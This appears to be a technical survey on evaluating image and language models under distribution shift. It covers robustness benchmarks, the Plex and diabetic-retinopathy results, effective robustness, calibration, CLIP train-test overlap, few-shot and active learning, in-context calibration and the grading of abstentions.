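Corruptions such as blur give the cleanest comparison, because the evaluator has each photograph with and without the corruption, so any change in the prediction must come from it. But a good score on corrupted photographs is weak evidence of robustness to other shifts. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over weakly or not at all to natural ones, such as newly collected photographs.

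New photographs may be harder to classify than the original ones. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so bad labels or unrecognizable pictures don't explain why models are less accurate on ImageNetV2. Evaluators who collect new data should make a similar comparison by asking people to label a sample of both sets.

The old and new test sets also need the same classes, or part of the difference in accuracy could come from one set having fewer or easier classes. ObjectNet, a collection of objects in varied scenes, shares only 113 classes with ImageNet, so Taori and colleagues compared each model's ObjectNet accuracy with its ImageNet accuracy on those 113 classes.

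Choosing test images that one model gets wrong biases the test against similar models. ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 network misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored near chance on ImageNet-A, while scores rose steeply among slightly more accurate models. ImageNet-A is useful for finding faults, but a model's error rate on it doesn't estimate its error rate on ordinary photographs.

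HANS tests whether a model relies on a specific shortcut when judging whether one sentence follows from another. In most training data for this task, pairs that share many words tend to have the answer "yes". But "The lawyer thanked the judge" shares every word with "The judge thanked the lawyer" and doesn't follow from it. A model that only matches words will do well on ordinary test pairs and badly on pairs like this one. Theoretical work suggests that making a model larger can't fully solve this problem, because a larger model can fit the misleading pattern too. Experimental results are more encouraging when the training data include a few counterexamples. Tran and colleagues found that larger language models generally did better on HANS and on the identity comments.

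Some tests check whether a model's predictions change between nearly identical inputs. ImageNet-Vid-Robust counts a model as right on a video frame only if it also labels the neighbouring frames correctly. Larger models did better in the Plex study, but Plex was no better than the unmodified model.

### Results for groups

An evaluator should report accuracy and a proper score, such as log loss, on both the old and the new data. Averages can still hide a group on which the model fails. For FMoW, a satellite image dataset in WILDS, models train on images from 2002 to 2013, and the evaluator reports their accuracy on the worst-performing region in images from 2016 to 2018.

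When there are many small groups, one may rank worst only by chance. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on every one of 100 groups, and each group has 50 test inputs. The lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 78%, even though no group is harder than another. The 5th percentile will be about 82%. A low percentile varies less by chance than the minimum, but it also needs to be compared with what chance alone would produce.

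Tran and colleagues used CIFAR images that an earlier study had divided into groups of similar content. They kept 30 groups of CIFAR-10 and 100 groups of CIFAR-100 out of training, then reported the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of accuracy across those groups. Large-scale pretraining appeared to account for most of Plex's advantage over the earlier study's models. BatchEnsemble helped more than the new last layer did.

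### The retinal scans in detail

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) introduced the retina test that Plex used. Its models were trained on 35,126 scans from the United States to detect sight-threatening disease. The test sets contain 42,670 more US scans and 2,929 scans from India, which are noisier and have visible artifacts.

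The first three models in the table are from Band and colleagues, who trained them from scratch. The others are from Tran and colleagues.

| Model | US accuracy | US log loss | India accuracy | India log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6% | 1.27 | 86.2% | 2.68 |
| Ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout | 91.6% | 0.25 | 87.6% | 0.92 |
| Ensemble with function-space inference | 90.6% | 0.28 | 88.9% | 0.58 |
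| Unmodified large model, pretrained on JFT | 88.7% | 0.30 | 85.5% | 0.49 |
| Plex, large, pretrained on JFT | 90.0% | 0.28 | 88.8% | 0.45 |
| Plex, large, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 89.8% | 0.28 | 88.4% | 0.44 |

Tran and colleagues compared Plex with the dropout ensemble, the most accurate system on US scans. On the Indian scans, Plex was more accurate by 1.2 percentage points, or about 35 scans. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so part of this difference could be due to chance.

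The difference in log loss is much larger, with 0.45 for Plex and 0.92 for the ensemble. Since the two systems make similar numbers of errors, the gap must come mainly from their confidence. If each were right on 88 of 100 scans, with 95% confidence in every right answer, the ensemble would need a typical confidence of about 99.9% in its 12 wrong answers to reach an average log loss of 0.92, while Plex would need about 97% to reach 0.45. In this example, a doctor who reviewed only the low-confidence scans would miss almost all of the ensemble's errors.

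A program that gave both diagnoses a probability of 50% on every scan would have a log loss of 0.69. The ensemble did worse than this on the Indian scans, despite being right 87.6% of the time. A program with the ensemble's accuracy that always stated 87.6% confidence would score 0.37, and one with Plex's accuracy that always stated 88.8% would score 0.35. Plex scored 0.45, which is much better than the ensemble but still worse than if it had stated the same confidence every time. On the US scans, both systems beat the constant-confidence baseline.

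The table also complicates the claim that pretraining improved accuracy under the shift, because the unmodified model pretrained on JFT was less accurate on Indian scans than the single network trained from scratch. The pretrained model's log loss was far lower, though, so pretraining seems to have helped mostly with confidence estimates in this case, while Plex's extra layers raised accuracy by 3.3 points. The models differ in size and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining.

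Plex also didn't beat every system trained from scratch on the Indian scans. The ensemble with function-space inference, a Bayesian method that works with a distribution over the network's outputs, classified 88.9% of them correctly. Tran and colleagues' comparison with the dropout ensemble is still useful in practice, because a hospital in the United States with no Indian data would have chosen that ensemble.

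AUROC would have been misleading. In this task, it is the chance that a diseased eye gets a higher predicted risk than a healthy one. For the dropout ensemble, it rose from 92.5% on US scans to 94.1% on Indian scans, while accuracy fell by four points. AUROC doesn't measure whether the probabilities are all too high or too low. Band and colleagues warn that someone who looked only at AUROC might wrongly conclude that these models were ready for use on the new scans. The problem was visible in the curves of accuracy against rejection rate, described earlier.

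Using even a small labelled sample from the new source to choose training settings can greatly improve performance on that source. Band and colleagues used 733 held-out Indian scans, together with US scans, to choose settings such as the learning rate, but did not train the models on the Indian scans. With these settings, the function-space ensemble reached 89.7% accuracy and a log loss of 0.42 on the Indian test scans, better than Plex on both measures, though its accuracy on US scans fell from 90.6% to 89.2%. The dropout ensemble's log loss on Indian scans improved from 0.92 to 0.58. A report therefore needs to state whether the settings were chosen using shifted data, since this can affect results as much as the choice of model.

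In the severity shift, all the shifted scans show severe disease, so accuracy is the share of severe cases detected, and a program that called every eye diseased would score 100%. The dropout ensemble detected 87.4% of these cases and the single network 74.4%. The evaluator has to read these figures alongside the results on milder and healthy eyes, where false alarms would show up.

### When the old test set predicts the new one

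Collecting new data is expensive, so it would help if accuracy on the old test set predicted accuracy on the new one. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on data resembling its training data. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a line.

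The line appears after applying the probit transform, Φ⁻¹(acc), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a small gain in accuracy takes a large improvement in the model. R² in the table measures how well a straight line fits the transformed accuracies, with 1 meaning a perfect fit.

| Familiar data | Shifted data | R² | Models |
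|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. The line usually lies below the diagonal, so models are less accurate on the new data, but models that do better on the old data also tend to do better on the new data.

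Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why this happens. Let two classes have normally distributed features with means *μ* and −*μ* and standard deviation *σ* in every direction. A linear classifier with weights *θ* then has accuracy

acc = Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)).

Now let the shift multiply *μ* by *a*, multiply *σ* by *g*, and move the means by a fixed distance in a random direction. With many features, a random direction is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to *θ*, so the move hardly affects the classifier. What remains is

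Φ⁻¹(acc_new) ≈ (a/g) · Φ⁻¹(acc_old).

If a/g = 0.7, models with 90%, 95% and 99% accuracy on the old data get about 82%, 88% and 95% on the new data. Every linear classifier loses accuracy according to the same rule, however it was trained.

The theory also suggests that the line should disappear when the shift changes the pattern of variation in the data. Natural images vary much more in some directions than in others, since neighbouring pixels are usually alike, while ordinary Gaussian noise varies equally in all directions. When Miller and colleagues added such noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images. Pretraining can also break the line, because the pretraining data may contain information about the shift. The direction of the shift is then no longer random relative to the model.

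The most worrying exception is Camelyon17, a medical imaging dataset. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue from the hospitals in their training data had anywhere from about 50% to 95% on tissue from a new one. The task has two possible answers, so 50% is no better than guessing. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the variation, but training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced it. A hospital that chose a model by its accuracy elsewhere could therefore get one that is useless on its own patients' tissue.

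A high R² also doesn't guarantee that the trend will identify the better of two similar models. Miller and colleagues tested models with a wide range of accuracies, which makes the overall trend easy to see. But in the retina study, the serious candidates differed by only a few points, and the best system on US scans wasn't the best on Indian ones. The line also describes only accuracy, so it doesn't predict log loss.

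### Effective robustness

If accuracy on new data mostly follows accuracy on old data, a method that raises both may have done nothing specific to the shift. Taori and colleagues separate the two effects with a measure called effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_old(f)),

where β(x) is the accuracy on the new data that one would expect from an ordinary model with accuracy *x* on the old data. They estimate β by fitting a line to 78 standard ImageNet models, on a scale that, like the probit, stretches both ends.

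In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, and a second model's falls from 90% to 76%. If the fitted line predicts 69% for an ordinary model that starts at 80%, and 83% for one that starts at 90%, the first model has an effective robustness of +6 points and the second −7. The first handles the shift unusually well for its initial accuracy, but the second is still slightly more accurate on the new data. A researcher looking for methods that reduce the damage from a shift should study the first model, while an operator who only wants the fewest errors should use the second.

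A method can even gain effective robustness by making a model less accurate. Adversarial training trains a network on images with small alterations designed to fool it. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, networks trained this way had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But when Taori and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks with and without the method, the networks trained with it were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames. They had lost so much accuracy on the original frames that the line predicted even lower accuracy on the shifted ones. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new data when a method is applied to a given model. A useful method has to be positive on both measures.

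Few methods passed. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which brought only small gains in effective robustness. On the shift from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, a model trained on one billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points, and one trained on JFT's 300 million images gained 1.1. Extra data did not always help, as another model trained on the same JFT images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

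The measure depends on how well the line fits the results. On Camelyon17, no line fits, so "expected accuracy" has little meaning. The evaluator also needs results from many ordinary models, which exist for ImageNet but rarely for a company's own data. Without those results, it makes more sense to report both accuracies and leave ρ out.

### Calibration under shift

When accuracy falls on new data, a calibrated model stays calibrated only if its confidence falls by the same amount. Suppose a classifier assigns 90% confidence to every answer, and its accuracy drops from 90% to 75% on new data. If its confidence stays at 90%, its expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.15.

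Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that models that were well calibrated on familiar data were not always well calibrated under shift, and that ensembles performed comparatively well. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues reported that large pretrained models improved both accuracy and calibration under covariate shift. The Plex results are consistent with this. Across six image datasets that Tran and colleagues count as out-of-distribution, Plex's average ECE was roughly three percentage points lower than the unmodified model's, and scale helped as it did on familiar images. But two of the six datasets, CIFAR-10H and ImageNet ReaL-H, contain the original test images with new human labels. The average therefore combines the effects of changed images and disagreement about labels, and the four datasets with new or altered images should be averaged separately.

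For language, Plex also reduced ECE by about three points. Increasing model size raised accuracy on HANS and the identity comments but had no consistent effect on calibration. A larger model may therefore make fewer errors in a vulnerable group without its confidence scores becoming a better guide to the errors that remain.

Calibration rankings can reverse when the data shift. On US retinal scans, the dropout ensemble had an ECE of 0.02, and an ensemble that used another Bayesian method, mean-field variational inference, had 0.06. On Indian scans, the dropout ensemble's ECE rose to 0.09, while the other ensemble's stayed at 0.06. But under the severity shift, the dropout ensemble's ECE rose only from 0.01 to 0.03, the best result in the comparison. A method's calibration under one shift is therefore weak evidence of its calibration under another, even for the same disease.

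Models are less dangerous on unfamiliar scans if they become less certain about them. Band and colleagues tested whether this happened by using entropy to tell Indian scans from US ones. The dropout ensemble had an AUROC of 39.5%, worse than chance, so it tended to be more certain about the Indian scans. A hospital watching for a drop in average confidence would not have detected the change.

An evaluator who has some labelled data from the new source can refit the temperature on part of them and measure ECE and log loss on the rest. If both improve greatly, the model was mainly too confident overall. If log loss stays high, refitting the temperature isn't enough.

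### What counts as unseen

All these tests assume that the evaluator knows what images the model was trained on. That was easy to know for a network trained only on ImageNet's photographs, because paintings were new to it. But training images collected from the web probably include paintings, cartoons and sketches, and perhaps the test images themselves.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied this problem by removing images from CLIP's training set and retraining the model. They started with LAION, a public collection of web images with captions, and removed duplicates, leaving about 200 million images. They then ranked these by their similarity to a test set, such as ImageNet-Sketch, and removed the most similar ones. This lowered CLIP's scores more than removing dissimilar or random images did,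 so close matches in the training data had contributed to those scores.

But close matches explained only part of CLIP's performance. When the team removed enough images from LAION that it was no more similar to the test sets than ImageNet is, CLIP lost accuracy on some test sets but still did well overall. The method measures similarity with CLIP's own image features, so it can miss matches that CLIP doesn't represent as similar.

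The later study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), removed a whole domain, renditions, from CLIP's training data. It compared CLIP trained on LAION-Natural, a dataset built for the study that contains only natural images, with CLIP trained on a random sample of LAION. The two datasets were the same size because a smaller training set would lower accuracy by itself. CLIP trained without renditions did much worse on them at every scale tested. Replacing 13 or 16 million natural images with renditions greatly changed CLIP's accuracy on renditions but hardly affected its accuracy on natural images.

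These results are compatible because the first kind of removal could still leave many drawings in the training data, just not ones close to the test images. CLIP seems able to recognize a new sketch of a dog without having seen a nearly identical one, provided it has seen plenty of other sketches. It is much less able to do so when it has seen only natural images. By the second study's estimate, renditions make up roughly 8% to 14% of a random sample of LAION, or some 16 to 28 million of the 200 million images. The style of ImageNet-R is therefore familiar to CLIP but not to a network trained on ImageNet.

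Whether this overlap matters depends on the claim. An operator who wants to sort drawings can accept a model trained on millions of other drawings, since its accuracy on new drawings is a fair estimate of its performance in use. Overlap with the test images themselves is always a problem, because the model may have memorized answers to images that no user will send. Only a test on a domain missing from the training data can support a developer's claim that a model handles kinds of change it wasn't trained on. Plex's results on ImageNet-R can't support that claim without an account of which renditions JFT contains.

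Outsiders can't inspect the training data of many current language and vision-language models, let alone retrain the models without part of it. They can instead test a model on private inputs, or on inputs created after the developer stopped collecting data. This rules out exact copies, but the styles and topics may still be familiar. Comparing accuracy on these inputs with accuracy on older public inputs of similar difficulty gives a rough check for memorization. If accuracy is much lower on the new inputs, the evaluator should have people answer both sets before attributing the gap to memorization, because the new questions may be harder.

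## Measuring adaptation from few examples

An operator whose data differ from any public dataset can often label a few examples and adapt a pretrained model to them. Adaptation changes the model's answers and its confidence scores, so earlier measurements of either no longer apply.

### The few-shot protocol

In a *k*-shot test, the model gets *k* labelled examples of each class. Tran and colleagues used 1, 5, 10 and 25. An evaluator can proceed as follows:

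1. Set aside a test set that stays the same throughout.
2. Draw *k* labelled examples per class at random from the remaining data.
3. Run the pretrained model on them and record its features. The model itself stays frozen.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the class from the features.
5. Measure accuracy, log loss and ECE on the test set. Then add images from classes outside the list and measure how well the scores separate them, using AUROC.
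6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with new draws, and report the average and the spread.

"Few" refers to each class, so a 25-shot test on ImageNet's 1,000 classes needs 25,000 labels.

Many researchers use linear regression in step 4, which is enough for measuring accuracy. It fits a target of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, but its outputs can fall outside that range. For one photograph, it might give 1.2 for dog, −0.3 for wolf and 0.1 for fox. The top class is still dog, but these numbers aren't probabilities, and log loss is undefined if the animal is a wolf. Logistic regression applies the softmax function, which produces a predictive distribution that the evaluator can score.

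When logistic regression is trained on so few examples, its confidence depends mostly on the penalty that stops the weights from growing. Suppose a model has one feature, *x*, and the training data contains one dog with *x* = 1 and one wolf with *x* = −1. The fitted probability of dog is 1/(1 + exp(−*wx*)), and the training loss keeps falling as the weight *w* grows. Both *w* = 2 and *w* = 10 classify the two training images correctly, but a new image with *x* = 0.3 gets a 65% probability of dog if *w* = 2 and 95% if *w* = 10. With 1,024 features and 500 training images, a linear classifier can almost always fit every label, so its confidence also depends mostly on the penalty. A report should state the penalty, and the evaluator shouldn't choose it using test labels.

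Results also depend on which examples the evaluator happens to draw. Suppose two hypothetical models, J and K, have these accuracies with five examples per class:

| Draw | J | K | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 73% | 2 |
| 2 | 64% | 65% | 1 |
| 3 | 69% | 72% | 3 |
| 4 | 75% | 76% | 1 |
| 5 | 66% | 69% | 3 |
| Average | 69% | 71% | 2 |

K is better on every draw, but someone who tested J on the fourth draw and K on the second would put J ahead by ten points. A larger test set wouldn't help, because the variation comes from the training examples. Giving both models the same draws makes the comparison more reliable, because the standard deviation is about four points for each model's accuracy but only one point for the difference between them.

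### Plex's results on images

Tran and colleagues ran the few-shot tests on nine image datasets, including birds, cars, textures, satellite images and tissue slides. Larger models were more accurate. The choice of training method changed accuracy by 1 to 2 points, and BatchEnsemble's features were among the best.

Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K beat those pretrained on JFT in both prediction and the detection of unknown classes, although JFT is about ten times larger. Tran and colleagues suspect the reason is that ImageNet-21K is closer to the test datasets. ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from the same larger collection, so a model pretrained on ImageNet-21K may already have learned from many labelled pictures of a class that counts as new in the test. When the team fine-tuned on all of ImageNet instead of a few examples, the JFT models did better.

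More data from the same source helped. With 300 million JFT images, ten-shot accuracy on ImageNet stopped improving at 73.0%. With 4 billion, it reached 74.6% after the same number of training steps.

The team also compared frozen features with training all of the model's parameters, but only on ImageNet. With one example per class, frozen features did better, probably because full training overfitted. With five or more, full training was 2 to 3 points more accurate. That advantage may not carry over to tasks with fewer classes. Five examples per class is 5,000 images on ImageNet but only 185 on a pet dataset with 37 breeds, which is little data for training the large Plex model's roughly 325 million parameters.

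Increasing the size of the model or pretraining dataset hardly changed few-shot calibration or how well confidence scores ranked right answers above wrong ones. By contrast, calibration improved with both in the fully fine-tuned vision models. One possible reason is that few-shot confidence comes from a new last layer fitted to a handful of examples, and better features don't remove that layer's uncertainty. Detection of unknown classes did improve with model size. Higher accuracy and better detection therefore don't establish that the probabilities are more trustworthy.

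### Choosing which examples to label

The few-shot protocol draws its examples at random. In active learning, the model's own scores determine which examples people label next:

1. Label a small random set and fine-tune the model on it.
2. Run the model on the unlabelled pool and score every image.
3. Label the images with the most useful scores and add them to the training set.
4. Fine-tune again, and repeat until the labelling budget runs out.

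Tran and colleagues used margin sampling, which picks the images with the smallest margin between the top two classes. Suppose the model gives these probabilities for two images:

| Image | Dog | Wolf | Fox | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

Margin sampling picks image 1, even though image 2 has the lower maximum probability. Labeling image 1 should help the model distinguish dogs from wolves, since it gives the two classes similar probabilities for that image.

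In the Plex tests, the first labelled set had two images per class on average, each round added half as many images as there were classes, and labelling stopped at 20 per class. For CIFAR-10, this means starting with 20 labels and adding five at a time up to 200. The team compared margin sampling with random choice by asking how many fewer labels it needed to match the best accuracy that random choice reached. For Plex models pretrained on JFT, the savings were:

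| Dataset | Labelling budget | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 37.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 31.6% |
| ImageNet | 20,000 | 35.9% |
| Places365 | 7,300 | 10.3% |

On CIFAR-10, pretrained models reached the same accuracy with 125 labels chosen by margin sampling as with 200 chosen at random. Without pretraining, margin sampling was no better than random choice. A model without pretraining started at about 20% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%, so its margins probably carried little information about which images were worth labelling. Pretrained models started at 50% or more. They also learned faster, needing roughly 10 labels to go from 50% to 60%, while the model without pretraining needed about 200 to go from 20% to 30%.

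Each model's savings are measured against its own baseline, so they can't be used to rank models. Margin sampling saved only about 20% of the labels for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, yet on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet those models were more accurate than the ones pretrained on JFT. Plotting accuracy against the number of labels shows both the savings and the differences in accuracy between models.

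An operator also can't use the chosen images to measure calibration or set a threshold. Margin sampling selects images the model is unsure about, so accuracy on them will usually be far below accuracy on ordinary inputs. Both tasks need a separate random sample, and the savings above don't account for labeling it.

### Later tests of the active-learning results

Later work has tested Plex's label savings more directly than its other adaptation results. *Feature Alignment* (2024) measured margin sampling with pretrained models on ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a pet dataset. It also counted the cost of computation, which matters because fine-tuning a large model after every batch can cost more than the saved labels would have. Its method, which selects images with a proxy that needs less computation, needed fewer labels and had a lower total cost than an earlier proxy method.

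*Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models* (Gupte, Aklilu and colleagues, 2024) studied small labelling budgets with the newer models DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. It examined how to choose the first images to label, how to keep each batch varied, and how to balance uncertain images against typical ones. Margin sampling alone ignores variety, so it could fill a whole batch with near-copies of one confusing image.

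Margin sampling does seem to help in some cases without pretraining. *Is margin all you need?* (2022) tested it on tabular data with and without pretraining and reported relative gains of about 1% to 4% over random choice. But *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (2022) proved that it can be worse than random choice for logistic regression with many features, and found poor results with deep networks on several image tasks. An operator who fits only a logistic regression on frozen features is close to the case in that proof, whereas Plex's savings came from fine-tuned networks, so this operator should test random choice as well.

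The finding that pretraining matters more than the few-shot method is consistent with other work. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which fits simple classifiers to frozen features, cites several earlier studies in which feature quality mattered more than the adaptation algorithm. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison between ImageNet-21K and JFT because JFT isn't public. Researchers have studied few-shot calibration much more since 2022, but mostly with different models and adaptation methods.

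### Adapted vision-language models on new classes

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with text such as "a photo of a dog". Prompt tuning replaces the words around the class name with vectors learned from a few labelled images. The rest of CLIP stays unchanged, so a user can still add classes that had no images in tuning. The usual test therefore splits a dataset into base classes, which supply the training images, and new classes. The model is given the names of the new classes, unlike in open-set recognition, so the evaluator can measure accuracy and calibration on them.

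*Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) ran this test on photographs of cars. CLIP was almost perfectly calibrated before tuning. CoOp, the standard prompt-tuning method, stayed well calibrated on base classes but became overconfident on new ones. KgCoOp, which limits how far the prompts can change, stayed calibrated on new classes but became underconfident on base ones.

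*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 11 datasets, with 16 training images per base class. MaPLe, which appears in the table, tunes the image side of CLIP as well as the text side.

| Method | Base accuracy | Base ECE | New accuracy | New ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, not tuned | 69.5% | 3.58% | 74.3% | 4.43% |
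| CoOp | 81.0% | 6.35% | 68.3% | 12.45% |
| MaPLe | 82.4% | 3.19% | 75.2% | 5.76% |
| KgCoOp | 81.2% | 6.02% | 73.7% | 3.71% |

CoOp's higher calibration error on base classes comes largely from one aircraft dataset, where its ECE was 25.70%. Without that dataset, its average ECE would be 4.41%. The problem is much more widespread on new classes, where CoOp's ECE was higher than untuned CLIP's on 10 of the 11 datasets. An evaluator who tested only the classes used in tuning would miss this problem.

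ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so a report should include average confidence minus accuracy for each group of classes. Sharifdeen and colleagues found that tuned models tended to be underconfident on base classes and overconfident on new ones. A single temperature can't correct both, because raising it lowers confidence on all classes. In their results, temperature scaling lowered CoOp's ECE on new classes, but only to 9.45%, and raised MaPLe's to 7.28%.

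Those comparisons are less precise than they look. Temperature scaling never changes the top class, so it cannot affect accuracy, yet CoOp's average base accuracy is 81.0% without it and 83.1% with it. The two rows must therefore differ in training run or some other part of the set-up, and that difference may also explain part of the change in ECE.

Sharifdeen and colleagues propose adding two penalties during tuning. The first encourages a large and steady gap between the right class's logit and the highest wrong one. Used alone, it can worsen overconfidence on new classes, because it can also widen the gap in favour of a wrong class. The second keeps the average and spread of the class-name features close to those of untuned CLIP. Together they reduced CoOp's ECE on new classes from 12.45% to 4.79%, with an accuracy of 69.3%, but untuned CLIP was better on both measures. With MaPLe, the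 penalties gave an ECE of 4.23% and an accuracy of 75.1%, both slightly better than untuned CLIP. Any test of an adapted model should therefore include the unadapted one as a baseline.

### Examples in a language model's prompt

A language model can adapt without further training if the user puts labelled examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Unlike in logistic regression, the order and format of the examples affect the result as well as their content. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) found that GPT-3's few-shot accuracy varied greatly with such choices. The paper uses "calibration" to mean correcting the model's bias towards certain answers to improve accuracy, and its results don't show whether the model's probabilities match observed frequencies.

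Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured that second property in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*. They used the probability of the answer token as the confidence and averaged the results over ten repetitions of each experiment. The table gives accuracy and ECE for LLaMA-30B, an early open model, on four of their eight tasks.

| Task | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples |
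|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 60.7%, 0.083 | 93.0%, 0.163 | 96.4%, 0.112 | 96.4%, 0.080 |
| AGNews (topics of news articles) | 37.0%, 0.261 | 83.0%, 0.043 | 82.1%, 0.049 | 85.5%, 0.047 |
| CB (whether a statement follows from a text) | 50.0%, 0.069 | 69.6%, 0.312 | 81.4%, 0.192 | 79.6%, 0.181 |
| OpenBook QA (science questions) | 38.6%, 0.036 | 56.1%, 0.231 | 64.8%, 0.206 | 66.2%, 0.191 |

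Zhang and colleagues conclude that calibration tends to get worse with the first examples and then improve. It did get worse at first on six of the eight tasks. The evidence for the later improvement is weaker, since only three of the seven tasks with eight-example results had a lower ECE with eight examples than with none.

Examples can raise ECE while improving the probabilities overall, so an evaluator who tracks only ECE could reject a large improvement. On SST-2, one example doubled ECE but raised accuracy by 32 points. If the gap between confidence and accuracy were the same for every answer, the Brier score would fall from about 0.245 to 0.092.

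Correcting the probabilities was harder than for ordinary classifiers. On a related model, LLaMA-2-7B, with one example in the prompt, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.223 to 0.197 on SST-2 but raised it from 0.316 to 0.357 on CB. Scaling-binning, which fits a correction and then replaces the scores in each bin with their average, reduced ECE to 0.007 on SST-2 and 0.109 on CB. However, averaging within bins can erase useful differences between answers. The method also needs a labelled dataset to fit, so a user with only eight labelled examples can't apply it.

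In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) found a similarly irregular pattern in newer models. Accuracy usually rose as they added examples, but ECE moved erratically. On one test of when to call a software tool, ECE got worse while accuracy stayed stable. To correct this without more labels, they use the examples in the prompt as a small validation set. As the model processes the prompt, it assigns probabilities to each example's label before reaching that label, so a program can check whether its prediction was right.

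Such a check is noisy by itself. If a model averages 90% confidence on 20 examples and gets 14 right, it looks overconfident by 20 points, but the standard error of its accuracy is about 10 points. Dhar and colleagues therefore trained a small network, CalibFormer, on records from three language models over ten tasks. For each example in the prompt, CalibFormer receives the two highest class probabilities and three measures of how well the language model did on the previous example. It then estimates the chance that the language model's answer to the user's actual input is right.

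Further tests of CalibFormer covered eight other tasks and four other models. With examples chosen for their similarity to the input, it reduced average ECE for Phi-4-mini, a small open model, from 18.3% to 6.1%. With randomly chosen examples, it reduced ECE for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 12.2% to 4.5%. This suggests that patterns of overconfidence are similar enough across models for a correction to transfer. The method needs the model's probabilities for the labels in the prompt, so it can't work with a provider that returns only text.

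Adding many more examples doesn't reliably improve accuracy. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) tested up to 400 examples on mathematics problems and 250 on hard science questions, and found no improvement over using a few. In one comparison, accuracy fell and the model broke the required answer format more often.

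## Scoring language models that can decline to answer

A language model writes free text, so it can decline to answer by writing "I don't know". An evaluator therefore has to decide whether each reply is an answer, whether the answer is right, and how many points an abstention should earn. An image classifier, by contrast, always picks a class from a fixed list, and the operator sets a threshold to withhold its doubtful answers afterwards.

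### Grading free text

A question can have several right answers, or one right answer that people write in several ways. Some replies are only partly right. If the question is when someone was born and the answer is 30 September, "in autumn" is true but too vague. An automatic grader has to handle all these cases, and its mistakes affect the model's score.

The simplest graders compare text. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six AI agents on questions about financial documents. The grading program accepted a reply if it contained the reference answer, a listed alternative, or a number close enough to the right one. A later audit found that the program's mistakes were mostly rejections of right answers, such as "$8.4M" where the reference was "$8.4 million". Adding such equivalents changed 46 of roughly 1,470 verdicts, all from "wrong" to "right".

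A longer list of accepted forms can only raise scores, so Sánchez also checked 84 answers by hand, without seeing which model wrote them. Both the program and a second automatic check had accepted 25 of these answers, and all 25 were right. Because the sample is so small, the program could still be wrong on up to 13% of the answers it accepts.

Many evaluators use a second language model as the grader because it can recognize paraphrases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) warns that such graders may occasionally accept a wrong answer. With either kind of grader, evaluators should check random samples of both accepted and rejected replies.

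### Questions this model can't answer and questions nobody can

A model may not know a fact that other sources contain, such as a minor politician's year of birth. Other questions are unanswerable. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight.

A dataset can use the same label for every model on the dog owner's question, because every model should decline to name a dose. For the politician's birth year, abstaining is right only if the model being tested would have answered wrongly, and the evaluator can find that out only by making it guess. *I-CALM* therefore lets the model answer or abstain first, then prompts it for its best guess after each abstention.

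### How accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average, compared with 0 for abstaining, so guessing raises the expected score even when *p* is 1/365. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

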